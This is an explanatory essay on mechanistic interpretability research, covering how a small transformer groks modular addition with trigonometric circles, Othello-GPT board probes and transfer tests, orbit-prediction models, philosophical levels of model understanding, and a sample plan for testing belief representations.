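Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The numbers added run from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any total of 113 or more, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

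The finished network places each number on a circle. It turns the number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and does the same with b. It then combines the pairs using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network in effect rotates a point by the angle for a and then by the angle for b. Adding 113 brings the point back to where it was, so the network doesn't need to subtract 113. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

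A single circle would not be precise enough. With k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 would score 1 and the next number would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Of the 512 neurons in the network's MLP, 433 closely followed a formula made of waves with just one of these frequencies. Replacing those neurons' activations with values calculated from the formula did not change accuracy. They also found that the MLP affects the answer almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the average penalty. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) the network would get by guessing.

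This evidence is unusually strong because the formula specifies what hundreds of neurons should do on every possible input, so a wrong account could have failed in many places.

A tester could have tested the network on all 12,769 sums without discovering any of this, because a network that added in the ordinary way and subtracted 113 from any total of 113 or more would give the same answers.

Scores also gave little sign of when the network learned its method. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the penalties on both the training sums and the unseen ones stayed flat, so the network seemed only to have memorised its training data. But when Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies out of the outputs of copies saved during this period, performance on the training sums suffered steadily more in later copies, because the network was already coming to rely on the circles. Its accuracy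 on unseen sums jumped only later, as a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers.

The researchers could make this measurement only because they had already worked out the method the network ended up learning, and they could not use it to predict when the jump would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work on a network that performs only one task. The dial-like neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that larger models add in a related way, but the explanation of how they do it is much less complete.

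### A board inside a network

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known attempt to find out whether a network can keep track of a changing situation, which modular addition does not require because its answers are fixed. The attempt uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc's current colour therefore depends on later moves as well as on who placed it.

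In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues presented Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts the next move in a game of Othello from the list of moves so far. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it has 25.3 million weights and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it still predicted legal moves in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

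Kenneth Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty, and these did badly. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. But as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, a flexible probe might have computed the board state itself. Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg addressed this worry by training linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were almost always right. The new labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move, stated in those terms, is the same for both players.

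Even an accurate probe needs to be compared with a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained baseline classifiers on a record of who had placed each disc, without any later colour changes. These classifiers were 80% accurate at labelling squares black, white or empty, compared with 74% for the linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations. When the labels were mine, yours and empty, the baseline was 81% accurate and the linear probe 99%. The second probe must therefore be detecting the effects of the colour changes, which the record leaves out.

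Interventions then showed that the network uses this information. When Kenneth Li and colleagues altered the activations to represent one disc as the other colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got a similar effect by editing the activations along directions they had found with linear probes.

### Using the board for something new

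Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the state of the board when they learn a new task. They trained their own networks, including a transformer with more layers than Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. About 90% or more of the networks' first-choice moves were legal. The researchers then labelled each board 0 or 1 arbitrarily and trained each network a little further on 100 labelled examples, repeating this with 100 different sets of labels.

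Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A network that relies on the board should give both orders the same label, and it should not consistently give the same label to different boards. Vafa and colleagues scored both properties on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The table compares networks already trained on Othello with networks that started the new task from random weights. Mamba is an architecture that does not use attention.

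| Network | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, random start | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, random start | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Training on Othello lowered the second score in all five architectures, so the trained networks were more likely than before to treat different boards as if they were the same. The first score rose in every architecture except the transformer, where it did not change.

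Networks were more likely to confuse two boards, giving them the same label, if both allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because the difference between such boards does not matter for choosing the next legal move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, its predicted board often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The labelling test used only positions from the first ten moves of closely related openings, so results could differ later in the game.

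These findings may seem to contradict the earlier ones, but the tests ask different questions.

| Test | What it measures | Result in Othello |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Whether a simple formula can read the board from the activations | It can, in terms of mine and yours |
| Intervention | Whether changing that information changes the next move | It does |
| Transfer test | Whether the network builds on the board when it learns a new task from a few examples | Often it does not |

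A network can use a representation to choose its next move without relying on that representation when it learns something else. Further training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the penalty, and some other pattern may be easier to use. The results also come from different networks, so differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. To rule that out, researchers would have to run all three tests on the same network.

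The transfer results do count against the broader claim that a network has a general-purpose model of the game if the board can be read from it. Networks that scored worse on the labelling test also learned other tasks about the board less well, such as judging which player has more discs, so the weakness has practical consequences.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues did a similar experiment with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

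m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

The force predictions were poor. To find the law they followed, the researchers used a program that searches for simple formulas. It produced a different law for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses and distances, the same search recovered Newton's law.

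The network had therefore learned to predict orbits without acquiring anything that helped it learn about gravity. An astronomer can likewise predict where a planet will be by continuing its ellipse, without calculating any forces. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiment's design was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were no more alike than two on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned this layout only roughly, so it could hardly have calculated a force that depends on accurate distances.

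They then trained transformers on simplified orbits, using ordinary coordinates and adding some noise to the inputs. When networks were given 100 earlier positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from their activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but forces less well (about 0.9). When networks were given only two positions, the probe read forces better (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.9). The networks given 100 positions made better predictions.

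Liu and colleagues used probes, so they showed that the forces can be read from the network, but not that the network calculates with them. The comparison still changes how to interpret the original failure, because a network that lacks Newton's description may have Kepler's. Similarly, linear probes for "black" and "white" had failed to recover a board state that probes for "mine" and "yours" could recover. When researchers fail to find a representation, they rule out the description they looked for, but the network may still represent the same facts in another way.

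### Three levels of understanding

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that some language models have forms of understanding. They define understanding as grasping how things are connected and distinguish three levels of it.

| Level | What the model connects | Main example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet | What activates the feature, and what happens when researchers amplify it |
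| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | The board in Othello-GPT | Probes and interventions |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through one rule | The circles in the modular addition network | The formula, the ablations and the unseen sums |

Researchers look for three properties in a feature that seems to represent a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature should be sensitive, responding to the bridge in any language and in pictures. It should be specific, because a feature for all famous landmarks would respond to the bridge too. It should also have a causal role in what the model does. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested all three in 2024. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature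 can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does, because that strength never occurs in ordinary use.

The evidence for the highest level comes mainly from a network that can only add. Beckmann and Queloz point to more limited circuits in large models, such as one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to detect when a line of text is near its maximum length. They also accept that learning a rule in training differs from discovering a new one while solving an unfamiliar problem.

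They see the biggest limit in the models' "motley mix" of mechanisms. Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but it also uses narrow rules for particular squares, and some of its neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late on. It seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves. In language models, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logic of simple arguments correctly, whatever their subject. Other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are plausible and can overwhelm this circuit, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises.

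In 2025, Merullo and colleagues found a way to separate some of these mechanisms. They distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind made models much worse at reciting memorised text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning.

Finding a good mechanism in a model does not show that the mechanism produced any particular answer. A model may contain a sound circuit for logic and still accept an argument because its conclusion sounds familiar. To find out whether the model used the circuit, researchers have to trace how it reached that answer.

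The argument also depends on the definition of understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses its own definition and concludes from the same Othello experiments that the network has a systematic understanding of the game. Someone who thinks understanding must carry over to new tasks could accept all the probe and intervention results and still disagree, citing Vafa and colleagues. Beckmann and Queloz describe understanding as helping in new situations, so the transfer results matter for their argument too.

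### Why a mechanism does not name itself

Even a complete description of every part of a language model would not settle which parts, if any, to call its working memory, because that depends on how researchers define the term. In people, working memory holds a few items for a short time while they think. A transformer can use attention to retrieve information from any earlier token, it adds intermediate results to the residual stream, and it can write notes in its reasoning. All three qualify if working memory means whatever keeps information available for the current task, but perhaps none does if it has to be a small store that overflows easily.

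Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, advise caution about treating models as explanations of the human mind, partly because layers and attention heads don't correspond neatly to terms such as working memory or analogical mapping. Many different physical mechanisms can also perform the same function, just as a clock can run on a spring or a battery.

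Even networks trained on modular addition can work differently inside. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, and that simple networks without attention use many more frequencies than transformers do. As its title suggests, the paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind them all. Whether these networks use the same method depends on how detailed the description is.

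*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) warns against the related mistake of assuming that finding a component explains a mechanism. An explanation should specify the parts, what each one does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. For example, researchers traced a model's recall of certain facts to its middle MLP layers, but editing those layers was not a reliable way to change the facts.

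Neuroscientists have had the same trouble. They had long known which brain areas were involved in processing speech, but understood those areas better only after proposing a series of steps that speech processing might require. Projects to map the brain's connections in full detail, in the hope that this would explain its functions, have disappointed some critics. Vilas and colleagues conclude that researchers should work at several levels at once, describing what the system does and why, what steps would achieve it, and which parts carry out those steps.

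The modular addition study worked so well partly because the first level was already settled. Everyone agrees on what it means to add modulo 113, but people don't agree on what it means to understand a story.

Shah and colleagues propose four stages for comparing a model with people. Researchers adapt a human experiment for the model, state a "linking hypothesis" about which measurement of the model corresponds to which measurement of people, compare the results, and repeat the comparison with other models or altered versions of the same one. A common linking hypothesis is that people take longer to read words to which the model gives a low probability. A model may match people closely under one linking hypothesis and poorly under another. Researchers can also link human measurements to the model's activations, but they still have to justify the link.

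### Testing whether a model represents beliefs

Researchers can combine these methods to test a single claim, such as "this model represents other people's beliefs". The following plan illustrates how, using invented stories and figures.

The researchers begin with a definition. They might say that a model represents a character's belief if it has an internal state that specifies what the character thinks is true, this state can differ from the model's state for what is actually true, and the model uses the first state to predict what the character will do. This definition does not require the model to work the way people do.

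In every story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer, and Ben later moves them to a bag. The model must predict where Anna will look first. The columns show the answer it would produce under each of three rules.

| What else happens | Where the keys are | Where Anna put them | What Anna believes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna is out and hears nothing | bag | drawer | drawer |
| Anna watches Ben through a window | bag | drawer | bag |
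| Ben tells Anna, who trusts him, that they are on the shelf | bag | drawer | shelf |
| Ben tells Carla, but not Anna, that they are on the shelf | bag | drawer | drawer |

The last story is meant to catch a model that repeats the last place mentioned. The claim gains support if the model's answers match the right-hand column on repeated tries and with new names, objects and wordings, but answers that match another column count against it. When a model fails, the researchers should also ask it where the keys are and what Ben said, since it may have lost track of the story.

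Good answers would not rule out some other explanations. For example, the model might have separate rules for windows, messages and absences, with no common representation of what Anna believes.

The researchers next record activations at the end of each story, before the question, and train a linear probe to predict from them where Anna thinks the keys are. Her belief has to vary independently of the keys' real location, because if she were right in 90% of the stories, a probe that detected only the real location would score 90%.

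Researchers should train the probe for Anna's belief on stories in which she sees what happens and test it on stories in which someone tells her. They also need a baseline like Garg's, a classifier that uses only simple features of the text. If the probe scores 88% on the new stories and the baseline scores 85%, they have learned very little about the model. If the baseline scores 52%, the activations contain information about Anna's belief that those simple features do not.

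If the probe works only within one type of story, that would undermine the claim that the representation is general. A complete failure would be harder to interpret, as the Othello probes showed. The model might store whether Anna's belief agrees with the facts instead of storing "Anna thinks drawer". The researchers should test for this before they conclude that the information is missing.

Suppose the keys are in the bag, while Anna and Carla both think they are in the drawer. The researchers intervene by changing the model's activations along the direction the probe found, so that its representation of Anna's belief changes from "drawer" to "shelf".

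| Question | Answer before | Answer after, if the claim is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where will Anna look? | drawer | shelf |
| Where are the keys? | bag | bag |
| Where will Carla look? | drawer | drawer |

This pattern would be strong support, especially if the model also stopped expecting Anna to open the drawer in the rest of the story. If all three answers became "shelf", the change would probably just have made that word more likely. If none of them changed, the model might not use the information, or it might store a second copy elsewhere. The researchers should keep the change within the range of normal activations and compare it with equally large changes in random directions.

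Mixed results can also be informative. If the model often answers wrongly while the probe detects the right belief, and strengthening that signal corrects the answer, then the model represents the belief but doesn't use it reliably. Llama-3.1-8B failed in a similar way on many month questions, where it added correctly but then failed to name the month. If the model answers well but every probe and intervention fails, its behaviour still supports predictions about what it will say, but the claim about its representations has no direct support.

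The researchers could then use the transfer test and train the model on a few examples of a new task, such as predicting which character will be surprised. If it learns no faster than a version without the belief signal, the model may use the representation only to answer questions about where people will look. To claim that the model tracks beliefs as people do, the researchers would also have to give people the same stories, compare their errors with the model's, and repeat the work on other models. A model that passed the tests about Anna's keys might still fail on questions about what Anna thinks Ben believes, so the claim should specify which kinds of belief the tests covered.
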